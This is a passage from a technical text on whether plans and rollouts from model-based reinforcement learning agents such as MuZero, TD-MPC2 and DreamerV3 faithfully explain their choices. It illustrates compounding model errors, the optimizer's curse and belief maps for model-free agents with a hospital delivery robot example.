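The policy network matters here because random sampling rarely finds a good long plan. Chang and colleagues calculate this for a task with ten possible actions, only one of which is right at each step. With 1,000 random sequences, the chance that at least one is entirely right is

1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

where n is the number of steps. This is about 63% for three steps and one in ten million for ten. A planner can only choose among the sequences it has sampled, so "this plan scored best" may be true while a better plan never came up. If an engineer makes the short corridor look terrible and the robot still enters it, the reason may be that neither the random sampling nor the policy network proposed a workable trip down the long one. A faithful explanation of TD-MPC2's choice would have to say where the candidates came from.

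### When a policy network steers the search

MuZero's policy network has more influence because the search gives a bonus to the actions the network rates as more probable. The bonus matters most while an action has few visits.

Suppose a robot uses this kind of search, and the short corridor has a value of 0.6 and the long one 0.5, on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, but the robot's policy network gives the long corridor a probability of 95%. For simplicity, we keep the two values fixed during the search. With 50 simulations, the long corridor gets about 45 visits and the short one about 5, so the robot will most likely take the long corridor even though the short one has the higher value. With 800 simulations, the bonuses matter less, and the short corridor gets about 470 visits.

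An explanation that listed only the two values would fail the test, because it would imply that the robot switches corridors as soon as the short one has the higher value. With 50 simulations, the short corridor's value must be about 0.3 higher before it gets more visits than the long one. A faithful explanation would also have to include that the policy network gave the long corridor a much higher probability, but the search tree doesn't show why it did.

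The engineer can easily change a predicted reward in MuZero, but a predicted latent state is harder to change because its numbers have no predefined meaning. The policy network also takes the latent state as input, so changing that state could alter the network's action probabilities as well as the predicted value.

### Taking the planning out of MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of MuZero to measure how much it contributes when the agent acts. MuZero uses search to produce targets for training its policy network, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers trained variants on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small version of Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9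 board, and three tasks with simulated bodies. They rescaled the results so that 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the full agent.

| Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
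| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The last two rows matter most for explanation, because they differ only in whether the agent searches before it acts in the test. On six of the eight tasks, an agent that acted directly from its policy network kept between 88% and 100% of the full score. It kept 56% in Go, where its win rate against a strong amateur program fell from 72% to 40%, and 33% in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum and rarely receives a reward.

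Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps MuZero mostly while it learns. Their scores don't establish that the search tree rarely explains what the finished agent does, because two agents can choose different actions and score the same. More importantly, the search may agree with the policy network and still determine the action. Suppose the network gives the short corridor 95%, and the search also rates it higher, at 0.6 against 0.5 for the long one. Without the search, the robot would almost always take the short corridor. But if the engineer makes the model predict a blockage, so that the short corridor's value drops to 0.1, a search with 50 simulations will visit the long corridor more often and the robot will probably take it. The prediction of an open corridor therefore passes the test, even though removing the search would hardly have affected the robot's score.

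Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's learned model with the real simulator, which corrected every prediction, but the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator also gave the agent information that isn't visible on the screen, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. When they replaced the tree search with one that ignored the policy network and picked the action with the highest value, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. MuZero's good choices clearly depended on more than predicted values.

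### Tests on later agents

These results date from 2020 and concern one agent. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that planning helped the same algorithm more. They trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agents did substantially better with search than when they sampled actions from their policy networks. One explanation they consider for the earlier result is that the policy networks had already learned the best behaviour, leaving search little to improve.

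Some of this benefit may come from the value network, which scores the ends of the branches, rather than from the predicted events. He et al. therefore replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the learned model. Given enough simulations, search still improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. When they also removed the policy network's preferences from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. So even where planning makes a difference, an explanation of the action should include the policy network.

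For TD-MPC2, planning before each action appears to matter more. Chang and colleagues tested it with and without its planner, and the planner substantially improved performance on nearly all the control tasks. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2's policy network, acting alone, struggles with difficult tasks such as making a simulated dog or human run. If the network can't produce the behaviour by itself, the planner must be changing many of its actions.

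An experiment on robots comes closer to altering individual predictions. World action models are networks that learn from demonstrations, without rewards, to predict both the next stretch of video and the robot's movements. *Fast-WAM* (2026) suggests that predicting video may help mainly during training, and its robot skips the prediction when it acts. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared simulated robots that generated the future video when acting with robots that did not. On familiar tasks, the first group succeeded 97.8% of the time and the second 96.9%. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle or the lighting, the rates were 67.7% and 53.8%.

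This seems to show that the predicted video guides the robot's movements, at least in unfamiliar conditions, but Zhou and colleagues found that a robot can get most of the benefit without completing the video. They used a robot trained to generate video, whose model turns random noise into a clear video in ten passes. On the first pass, the part of the model's input that represents the future is still pure noise. When the robot acted on the network's internal signals from that pass alone, it still did better than the robots without future video, by between 8 and 90 percentage points in the four settings tested. Completing the other nine passes added at most 1.8 points, and in one setting it made the robot slightly worse.

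The robot succeeded about as often without the finished video, although a person watching it would probably take it for the robot's plan. The useful information was apparently in the network's preparation for predicting the video. Zhou and colleagues measured success rates, so some individual movements may still have depended on details of the picture. Testing this would require changing one object in the predicted video and checking whether the robot reached for a different place. The studies of MuZero and TD-MPC2 also leave this question open, because they compared scores after removing or replacing whole parts of the planner, rather than checking whether changing one prediction changed one choice.

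### When the model only trains the policy

Dyna is the simplest case of background planning. If an engineer changes the 90% to 50% in a Dyna robot's model, its stored values are still 6.4 and 5, so it still takes the short corridor on the next trip. If the robot keeps learning from simulated trips between deliveries, its stored values gradually adjust to the change. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the short corridor would on average fall below 5 after nine simulated trips, and the robot would then switch routes.

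DreamerV3 does the same with neural networks and latent states. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its parts:

- The encoder turns the current image into a latent vector.
- The sequence model keeps a running summary of earlier latent vectors and actions.
- The dynamics predictor estimates the latent vector from this summary, without access to the image. This lets the agent imagine steps that haven't happened.
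- Two more predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode will continue.
- The decoder turns the summary and the latent vector back into an image.
- The critic estimates the return from each state.
- The actor is the policy. It gives a probability for each action.

To train the actor, DreamerV3 starts from situations in its stored experience and simulates up to 16 steps from each, with the actor choosing the actions. It calculates the return of each simulated sequence from the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if the return was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

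For the delivery robot, suppose the actor starts by choosing each corridor half the time, so the critic's estimate at the junction is (6.4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.7. An imagined trip down the short corridor returns 7 if it is open, which is 1.3 above the estimate, and 1 if it is blocked, which is 4.7 below. The average return from the short corridor is therefore 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 × 4.7 = 0.7 above the estimate, while the return from the long corridor is always 0.7 below it. Over many imagined trips, the actor learns to prefer the short corridor.

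When DreamerV3 acts, it encodes the current image, updates its summary and samples an action from the actor, in Hafner and colleagues' words "without lookahead planning". Parts of the world model run at this point because they produce the actor's input, which is the latent vector and the summary. An engineer could therefore change the action by tampering with the summary. But the parts that would produce a displayed plan, such as the dynamics and reward predictors, have no influence on the action. If she made the reward predictor predict a very low reward in the short corridor, the robot would still enter it. This follows from how the agent is built, so no test is needed to establish it.

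A rollout made after the choice didn't produce that choice, but it can still be useful. Its actions come from the real actor, so if the model is accurate, it shows what the robot is likely to do next and what will happen. The images that Singh and colleagues generated for their coffee-making agents didn't produce the agents' choices either, because those agents also acted from a trained policy.

MR.Q, another agent that Chang and colleagues studied, is even further from planning. It learns to predict the next state only to improve its internal representations, and it never trains on imagined trips. Someone could probably turn its predictions into a rollout for display, but that rollout would have played no part even in training. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but adding TD-MPC2's planner made MR.Q perform worse.

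### Can training rollouts count as reasons?

A defender of background planning can object that this standard is too strict. The robot prefers the short corridor because thousands of imagined trips through it went well. If those trips had gone badly, the robot would have a different policy. A rollout from the same model shows the kind of experience that shaped the robot's behaviour, so calling the rollout irrelevant seems odd.

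The objection is right about the policy as a whole. An engineer could check it by changing the prediction before training instead of afterwards. She could train one robot with a model that predicts a 90% chance that the corridor is open, and another with a model that predicts 50%. If only the first came to prefer the short corridor, she could faithfully say that it learned this preference because its model predicted an open corridor. That explanation would also answer the hospital manager who wants to know what the robot generally does.

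But the explanation is about training in general, so it may not account for a particular choice. DreamerV3 keeps updating its world model while the actor learns, so the finished model may differ from the earlier versions that produced most of the imagined trips. If builders arrived late in training, a new rollout might show a corridor that is open half the time, while the actor still behaves as it learned to when the corridor was open 90% of the time. The display would then show a reason against the choice the robot had just made. The robot may also reach a junction that never appeared in its imagined trips, where the actor has to generalise from other junctions. A rollout from there would still look like an explanation, although no trip of that kind had contributed to the policy.

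Chance can also weaken the link between plan and action, as it did for the robot with the screen on its lid. If the trained actor gives the long corridor a probability of only 3% and the robot takes it on one trip, the training rollouts explain why the robot rarely goes that way, but not why it did that time.

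## What happens to the explanation when the model is wrong?

Since the builders moved in, the short corridor has been open only half the time, but the delivery robot still plans with its old 90%. Its plan and the building now disagree about the short corridor:

| Short corridor | In the plan | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is open | 90% | 50% |
| Average number of steps | 3.6 | 6 |
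| Average return | 6.4 | 4 |
| Advantage over the long corridor | +1.4 | −1 |

The middle column still accurately explains the robot's choice. But a nurse waiting for the parcel will read its numbers as a forecast, and they are all wrong for that purpose. She expects one delivery in ten to be late, when in fact half of them are.

The wording of an explanation can blur these two uses. "The robot took the short corridor because its model gave a 90% chance that it was open" is true. "The robot took the short corridor because it was probably open" sounds like the same explanation, but it also makes a false claim about the building. A program that turns plans into sentences should therefore keep the words "its model", even if they make every sentence clumsier.

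Learned models also go wrong in buildings where nothing has changed, and some parts of a plan suffer much more than others.

### Small errors over many steps

In a rollout, the model predicts each step from the state it predicted before, so a mistake at one step carries into the next. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and never corrected later, the chance that the rollout is still correct after 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. After 50 steps it is about 36%.

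Neither assumption is quite realistic. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that is wrong about one door is wrong in every plan that goes through it. In the extreme case, 2% of plans would be wrong from the first step and the other 98% would be right to the end. Errors can also disappear. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in small isolated environments, found that predictions of a spinning object became more accurate later, probably because the object came to rest.

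If a state consists of measurements, such as a position, it is more useful to know how far off a prediction is than whether it is exactly right. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit:

error after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Δ is the largest error the model can make in a single step. K, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much an action can multiply the distance between two states. If two robots start 1 cm apart and take the same action, they end up at most K cm apart.

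The proof adds one step at a time. After n − 1 steps, the predicted state is already some distance from the real one. The next action can stretch this distance by a factor of up to K, and the model can add up to Δ of new error:

error after n steps ≤ K × (error after n − 1 steps) + Δ

Applying this repeatedly gives the sum above. The argument works with the model's own K or with the environment's, so the smaller of the two sets the limit. (If the model predicts probabilities, the error is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the predicted probability to match the real distribution.)

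For a model that can be 1 cm off at each step, the limits are:

| K | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 cm | 9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 6 cm | 57 cm |
| 1.5 | 13 cm | 66 m |

The bound needs strong assumptions. The model's one-step error must never exceed Δ for any state and action. The sequence of actions must also be fixed in advance, which excludes a search tree with a separate continuation for a blocked corridor. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version for deterministic latent models that requires accuracy only for the states and actions that the rollouts visit. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but a planner may visit many states where nobody has checked the model's accuracy.

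K can also be enormous. If one robot is 1 cm to the left of another, it may catch on a door frame that the other clears, and a few steps later the two are metres apart. With such a large K, the bound allows almost any error. The bound is a worst case, though, and Asadi and colleagues show only that errors can reach it when the transitions are deterministic and linear.

Measured errors grow at very different rates. In *SmallWorlds*, a model called MoSim started with relatively low errors that then grew exponentially. The errors of three other models grew less, possibly because their predictions gradually came to depend less on the starting state and more on general patterns of motion. If so, a late step in one of their rollouts might look sensible but have little to do with the trip a person asked about. *PAN* (2025), which compares several video-generating models including its own, also found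 that accurate single-step predictions don't guarantee stable long rollouts, so an engineer who has checked only a robot's next predicted step can't assume the twentieth is reliable.

Imagined rollouts can also stay the same when the environment changes. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) tested a DreamerV3 agent that had learned to make a simulated body walk on floors with 13 different levels of friction. The agent's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. The researchers gave the world model five observations from each floor, had it imagine 64 steps, and measured how far the body's vertical motion departed from constant velocity at each step. In the simulator, this departure was larger on slippery floors, but in the imagined rollouts it was almost the same on every floor.

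A person watching those rollouts would probably get no warning about the floor. The test may have been unfair to the model, since five observations cover less than one full cycle of the walk. Schäfer and colleagues also tested only one body and one type of model. Still, the delivery robot has the same problem with the builders, because its predictions describe the world it trained in.

### The winning plan looks too good

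Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are all actually worth 5. Its predictions are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which here is the plan with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors is 1.54 on average, so a display would show the chosen plan as worth about 6.5, but the agent would receive 5.

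Comparing more plans makes this worse:

| Number of plans, all worth 5 | Average predicted score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They were writing about business decisions, but a planner that ranks its options by estimated value has the same problem.

The effect also distorts answers to "why not" questions. In the example with ten plans, the nine rejected plans have an average predicted score of 4.8. Someone who asks why the agent rejected one of them would be told that the chosen plan scored about 1.7 higher on average, although the two plans are equally good. The answer would be faithful, because the agent did choose based on that difference.

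The overestimate may be smaller than this in real planners, because plans made with the same model share many of its errors. If the model overrates every route through the east wing by 2 points, the error doesn't affect the choice between those routes. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of any two plans, the winner's average overestimate falls by half, to 0.77. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their original figures, confirm that the overestimate also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

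But a planner can also systematically favor errors in its model, which is worse than picking at random an error that happens to raise a route's score. Suppose the robot's model wrongly lets it drive through one wall. Most routes never touch that wall, but the best-scoring route goes straight through it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that exploit such errors and assign high values to trajectories that would never succeed.

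Testing the model on its training data may not reveal its errors. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit the errors of a model that is highly accurate on that data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that the errors can lie in a region with so little data that they barely affect the model's average error, but optimisation can still lead to that region.

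This may have happened to TD-MPC2 in tests that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report in *stable-worldmodel*. They trained several agents on recordings of an expert playing Push-T, in which the agent must push a T-shaped block into position. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of its attempts, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated the expert. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2's planner came up with actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the model's predictions were wrong.

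Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. If all predictions have equally large errors, and both the errors and the true values are normally distributed, the adjustment is

adjusted score = average + τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) × (predicted score − average)

Here "average" is the average true value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example with ten plans, τ is zero, so every plan gets an adjusted score of 5. If the true values had a standard deviation of 1, like the errors, a predicted 7 would become 6.

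This version of the adjustment never changes which plan ranks first, so a display could show both the planner's score for the plan, 7, and the value the person should expect, about 6. But if some predictions are less certain than others, the adjustment can change the ranking. A designer would then have to build it into the planner, because adding it only to the display could make the agent appear to have chosen a plan that ranked second.

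### Predictions for actions the agent rarely takes

He and colleagues measured how MuZero's errors depend on which actions the agent usually takes. They trained 80 agents, 30 on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They used deterministic versions of these environments so that randomness in the environment couldn't cause the model's errors. For each test, they gave the model a state and a sequence of actions, and compared the total reward it predicted with the total those actions earned.

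The models' errors were first measured on the agents' own behaviour, over up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, the same ranges used in training. The errors were close to zero over a few steps and grew steadily as the number of steps increased.

Next, they tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments, or 256 sequences per state in each. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This was true in all three environments and throughout training, and the pattern seemed to get clearer over time, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

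The researchers also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few to show it. When the researchers extended the test to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors became much larger.

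When a display answers a "why not" question by showing two rollouts side by side, the rollout for the agent's own action is probably more accurate, but viewers can't tell this from the pictures.

Some errors about rejected actions may also never go away. Suppose the robot has taken the long corridor only once, on a day when a row of beds held it up and it needed 9 steps. It now expects a return of 1 there. Unless it explores, it won't take that corridor again, so nothing will correct the estimate. If it had overestimated the return instead, it would have taken the corridor again and corrected the estimate. We should therefore expect the remaining errors about rejected actions to be mostly underestimates, which make the agent's choices look better justified than they are.

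A model can even ignore the action it is asked about. If the training data come from an expert who nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the model can predict the next state without taking the action into account. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, looked for this in models trained on expert recordings. They kept the state the same, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in states where the expert's behaviour followed a strong habit, such as moving towards the block in Push-T. (They note that a small change doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is wrong.)

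If the delivery robot had turned into the short corridor on nearly every training trip, its model might likewise predict the short corridor even when queried about the long one. A person would then see two almost identical futures, which is at least a noticeable sign of the error.

Nam and colleagues also tested the models on eight new tasks that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, such as steering around the block instead of pushing it. They gave some models the exact positions of everything, to test prediction separately from vision. On tasks with only free movement, these models' errors grew relatively little and sometimes shrank. On tasks that involved handling objects, the errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. So the robot's prediction for an empty corridor it rarely uses may well be acceptable, but its prediction of what would happen if it pushed a trolley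 aside deserves much less trust.

### Why good play proves little

An agent can perform well even when its model predicts poorly. Suppose the short corridor is really open 70% of the time, but the robot plans as if it were open 90% of the time. Both figures are above the two-thirds threshold, so the robot still makes the best choice on every trip by taking the short corridor. But its plans show a blockage on one trip in ten, when the corridor is actually blocked on three in ten.

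Errors can also cancel out. To measure a model's error for a whole policy, He and colleagues average the errors over all the action sequences the policy might choose, then take the absolute value. If a policy is equally likely to take either of two routes that actually return 4 and 6, and the model predicts 6 and 4, each prediction is off by 2 but the predicted value of the policy is exactly right. The value at the root of a search tree can be correct for the same reason, as in MuZero's Gomoku games, even though every trajectory below it is wrong.

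The experiments with Push-T support the same conclusion. Maes and colleagues ran 256 attempts in each of four settings, from the expert's starting situations to random ones with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors were larger in the less familiar settings. But within each setting, the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped, so an engineer couldn't have judged how accurate the predictions were from whether an attempt succeeded.

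Accurate predictions don't guarantee good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of LeWorldModel whose single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. When the goal was far away, planning with the two most accurate versions did worse than taking random actions, possibly because they led the planner to choose extreme actions.

Nam and colleagues suggest why an agent can succeed even when its model's predictions are inaccurate. In open space, many routes lead to the goal, and the planner needs to find only one that works. The agent can pass through different places from the ones the model predicted and still succeed, but the difference matters to a person who has read the predicted route as an explanation.

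### Can a person catch the mistake?

A defender of planning can reply that these mistakes are at least visible. The 90% is an estimate of how often the corridor is open, and a porter can check it by walking past. The robot's own trips also test it, because if the corridor were really open 90% of the time, three or more blockages in five trips would happen less than 1% of the time. After a week like that, an engineer has good reason to doubt the number and can change it to 50%.

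Without her, the robot would learn slowly. It found the corridor open on 18 of its first 20 trips, and a counting model gives those trips the same weight as new ones. The corridor is now open half the time, but the robot's estimate of the chance that it is open would take about 28 more trips to fall to two-thirds.

The engineer can also check the Q-value of 6.4 that a model-free robot stores. If the returns on recent trips average 4, the stored value is too high, but she can't tell from it whether the corridor is blocked more often or the detour has become longer.

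The model-free robot may also need her less, because it learns from each new return directly. In *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey*, Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2023) say model-free methods have the advantage of avoiding the selection bias caused by an imperfect model. But these methods can still suffer from the optimizer's curse, because the "max" in the Q-learning rule picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, just as a planner does.

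The defender's reply is good when people can read the prediction and something happens that could contradict it. "The corridor is open" meets both conditions. A latent state that nobody can decode isn't readable, so it is no easier to correct than a Q-value. And if the robot doesn't take the corridor, nothing happens that could contradict its prediction about it.

### Judging a plan before relying on it

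One safeguard is to show how uncertain each prediction is, provided that the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that events with a predicted probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. The short corridor was open on 18 of the robot's 20 trips, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97% for the probability that it is open. The robot should take the short corridor if the probability is anywhere in that range. An engineer would find this much more useful than "90%" alone. But the interval assumes that future trips will resemble the old ones, and since the builders arrived, the true probability has been 50%, well below the interval.

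Ensembles have a similar weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats agreement among several models as a reason for confidence, but models that all learned from trips made before the builders came will agree on roughly 90%. In the latent models that Berger and colleagues tested, disagreement fell during long rollouts while the errors kept growing.

Newer methods look for more specific warning signs. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 427 hours of video from 210 tasks. They found that its rollouts could look convincing while drifting from what would really happen, mainly where the model had little data, and they developed three signals that accurately predict where it will fail. *MEND* (2026) detects latent predictions that look numerically normal but decode to scenes that never happen. Its best score was 0.80,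 which means that, given one false prediction and one sound one, it would rate the false one as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to choose which plans a person should check first, but not to assume the others are sound.

A shorter horizon gives errors less time to build up. If the model is right 98% of the time at each step, a 5-step plan is entirely correct 90% of the time, compared with 67% for a 20-step plan. But with a shorter plan, more of the score comes from the terminal value, which the steps don't explain. A better display would keep the long plan and mark the step after which the model's predictions usually fail.

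Finding that step requires comparing predictions with outcomes. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) did this on Lunar Lander. Before training the model on a new episode, the researchers gave it the recorded states and the actions the agent had actually taken, then compared its predictions with the states the agent reached several steps later. They tested on new episodes because a model can look accurate on data it has already learned from. The test also needs the agent's real actions, since an agent that replans at every step often abandons its original plan. If the robot turns round halfway, for example, the missing delivery doesn't show that its model was wrong.

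The same researchers tried to avoid the build-up of errors with a model that predicts several steps ahead at once, and it was more accurate than repeated single-step predictions. But an explanation that jumps straight to the twentieth step leaves out the steps in between, which are what the person wanted to see.

With a log of predictions and outcomes, engineers would have found the error in the robot's 90% prediction within a few trips. They should sort such a log by how often the agent takes each action, much as He and colleagues ranked their sequences, because an overall average mostly reflects familiar routes. The log doesn't include actions the agent rejects, so someone has to send the robot down the long corridor now and then to check the prediction for it. If the model is right, each of those trips scores 1.4 points less.

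The last safeguard is to refuse to explain anything for which the model has too little data. This is sensible if the planner never considered the foil, since the answer would only be a guess made afterwards. But if the robot did compare the corridors and avoided the long one because of a prediction based on a single bad trip, that prediction is its reason, and a refusal would hide it. A better answer would be: "The robot avoided the long corridor because its model predicted 9 steps, based on one trip."

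The limits of the data are also hard to identify. In the tasks that Nam and colleagues designed, every position and movement was familiar on its own, and only the combinations were new. A program that checked each feature separately would not have refused. One that checked whole combinations might refuse nearly always, because almost every situation is new if described in enough detail. Neither program would help with the builders, because the robot has stood at that junction many times and it looks the same as before. Only the outcomes of the robot's trips can show that the 90% is out of date.

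## Can a model-free agent be explained in the same way?

A model-free delivery robot stores a value of 6.4 for the short corridor and 5 for the long one. It has no 90% figure that could go out of date. Researchers have found several ways to get more out of such a robot than these two values, and some of them recover a good part of what a plan would show.

### Saliency maps and split rewards

The most common explanations show what the agent is looking at. One example is a saliency map, a heat map over the agent's input image that marks the pixels that mattered most for its choice. In one method that Saulières describes, a program blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. In an example from Ms. Pacman, the map for "move right" highlighted Ms. Pacman and the pills to her right, but not the icon for her remaining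 life.

For the delivery robot, such a map might highlight the entrance to the short corridor. This shows which part of the picture affected the choice, but not what the robot expected to find there. The robot might be checking for a barrier, or it might just recognise the corridor by its door frame.

We can test the first reading by adding a barrier to the picture and seeing whether the robot turns away. Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran this kind of test on Atari games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They found that the explanations people drew from saliency maps were often subjective or impossible to falsify. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but someone still has to test it. Bush, Chung and colleagues cite this work in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as their reason for not using methods like saliency maps.

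Reward decomposition comes closer to the agent's expectations. The designer splits the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and picks the action with the highest total. If the robot's designer counts detour steps separately, the two corridors look like this:

| Type of reward | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
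| Ordinary steps | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Extra steps for a detour | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | 6.4 | 5 | +1.4 |

The last column is quite a good answer to "Why not the long corridor?", and it is faithful because the robot used these totals to choose. It shows that the robot allowed for detours. But the −0.6 could mean six extra steps on one trip in ten or one extra step on six trips in ten, and it appears only because the designer thought to count detours.

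Saulières also describes a method by Towers and colleagues in which the agent predicts the expected reward for each of its next n steps. For the short corridor, a well-trained robot would predict −1, −1 and 8 for the first three steps, −0.1 for each of the next five, and 0.9 for the ninth, which add up to 6.4. A person who knows that the final step of a delivery earns 10 − 1 = 9 can work out from the 0.9 that the robot expects to arrive as late as the ninth step on one trip in ten. The predictions therefore show the size of the risk without an environment model, but they don't show what causes the delay.

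### Two equally good paths

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can recover which states an agent expects to reach from the agent after ordinary training. They support the claim with a very small example.

An agent makes two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. The best total is 2 whichever way the agent starts, so one agent may learn to go up twice and another to go down twice. Both agents give the starting state a value of 2, so nobody can tell from that value which path an agent will take.

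From this, Yau and colleagues conclude that whenever a problem has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can reliably work out the expected outcome. But the ambiguity can also arise when there is only one optimal policy. The delivery robot has a single best route, and its 6.4 is still ambiguous.

But the example does not fully support the conclusion. An agent's full table of Q-values includes values for later states as well as the starting state. Anyone who knows that "up" leads to the upper state can use the table to see that the agent's best action there is also "up". If the agent rates both first moves at 2 and breaks ties at random, there is no single expected path to recover.

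### Keeping a record of expected visits

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected states while the agent learns. For every state and action, a belief map, H(s, a), stores how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning corrects a Q-value, the program corrects the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × ( 1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) )

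Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning rule with a count of one visit to the current state and action in place of the reward.

After enough training, the delivery robot's maps would on average contain the following, if we group similar states and treat the delivery as a state of its own:

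| Expected visits | After choosing short | After choosing long | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step into the short corridor | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Further steps if it is open | 1.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Further steps if it is blocked | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Steps in the long corridor | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Visits × rewards | 6.4 | 5 | |

The ungrouped map has a separate entry for the state "blocked corridor". With γ = 1 and at most one visit per trip, this entry equals the probability of a blockage, 0.1. The model-free robot can now report this probability, which its Q-value does not show.

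The bottom row matches the Q-values, and Yau and colleagues prove that it always will:

Σ over all states x and actions u of H(s, a)[x, u] × R(x, u) = Q(s, a)

The proof is by induction. If the map and the Q-values all start at zero, the two sides are equal before training. Each update then mixes an old entry with a new one in the same proportions on both sides. The old map and the next state's map already match their Q-values, and the added visit contributes the reward the agent just received, so the two sides are still equal after the update.

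This holds however inaccurate the Q-values are. Suppose an untrained robot takes its first step into the short corridor and receives −1. With α = 0.1, its Q-value becomes −0.1, and its map records 0.1 expected visits. That number is useless as a forecast, but multiplied by the reward of −1, it gives exactly the robot's Q-value.

Yau and colleagues trained two agents to play the card game blackjack, one well and the other on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent's map exaggerated the chance of going over 21 with another card, which explained why the agent stopped taking cards too early.

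The equality may not hold at first if the map starts with random numbers, but the map eventually converges to the true expected visits. The guarantee also requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, so for blackjack the researchers added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues explain that these networks start with random weights, so the proof fails at its first step. The second step would probably fail too, because one network learns the Q-values and another learns the map, and nothing ensures that their corrections match. The maps still looked informative for two deep agents, one balancing a pole on a cart and the other driving a taxi around a grid. But the researchers warn that a deep agent's map could show the wrong intention, and that someone might then "correct" the agent in a harmful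 way.

Even an exact map contains less than a plan, because it adds up visits over all possible futures and doesn't show the order of those visits. In the taxi task, the early maps overlaid several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys, and became clearer only as the taxi got closer to its goal.

The belief map also assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first action, so it can't be used to evaluate a whole route that the agent would never take. Subtracting one map from another does explain why the agent didn't choose the long corridor, and for the taxi it revealed two different, equally good routes.

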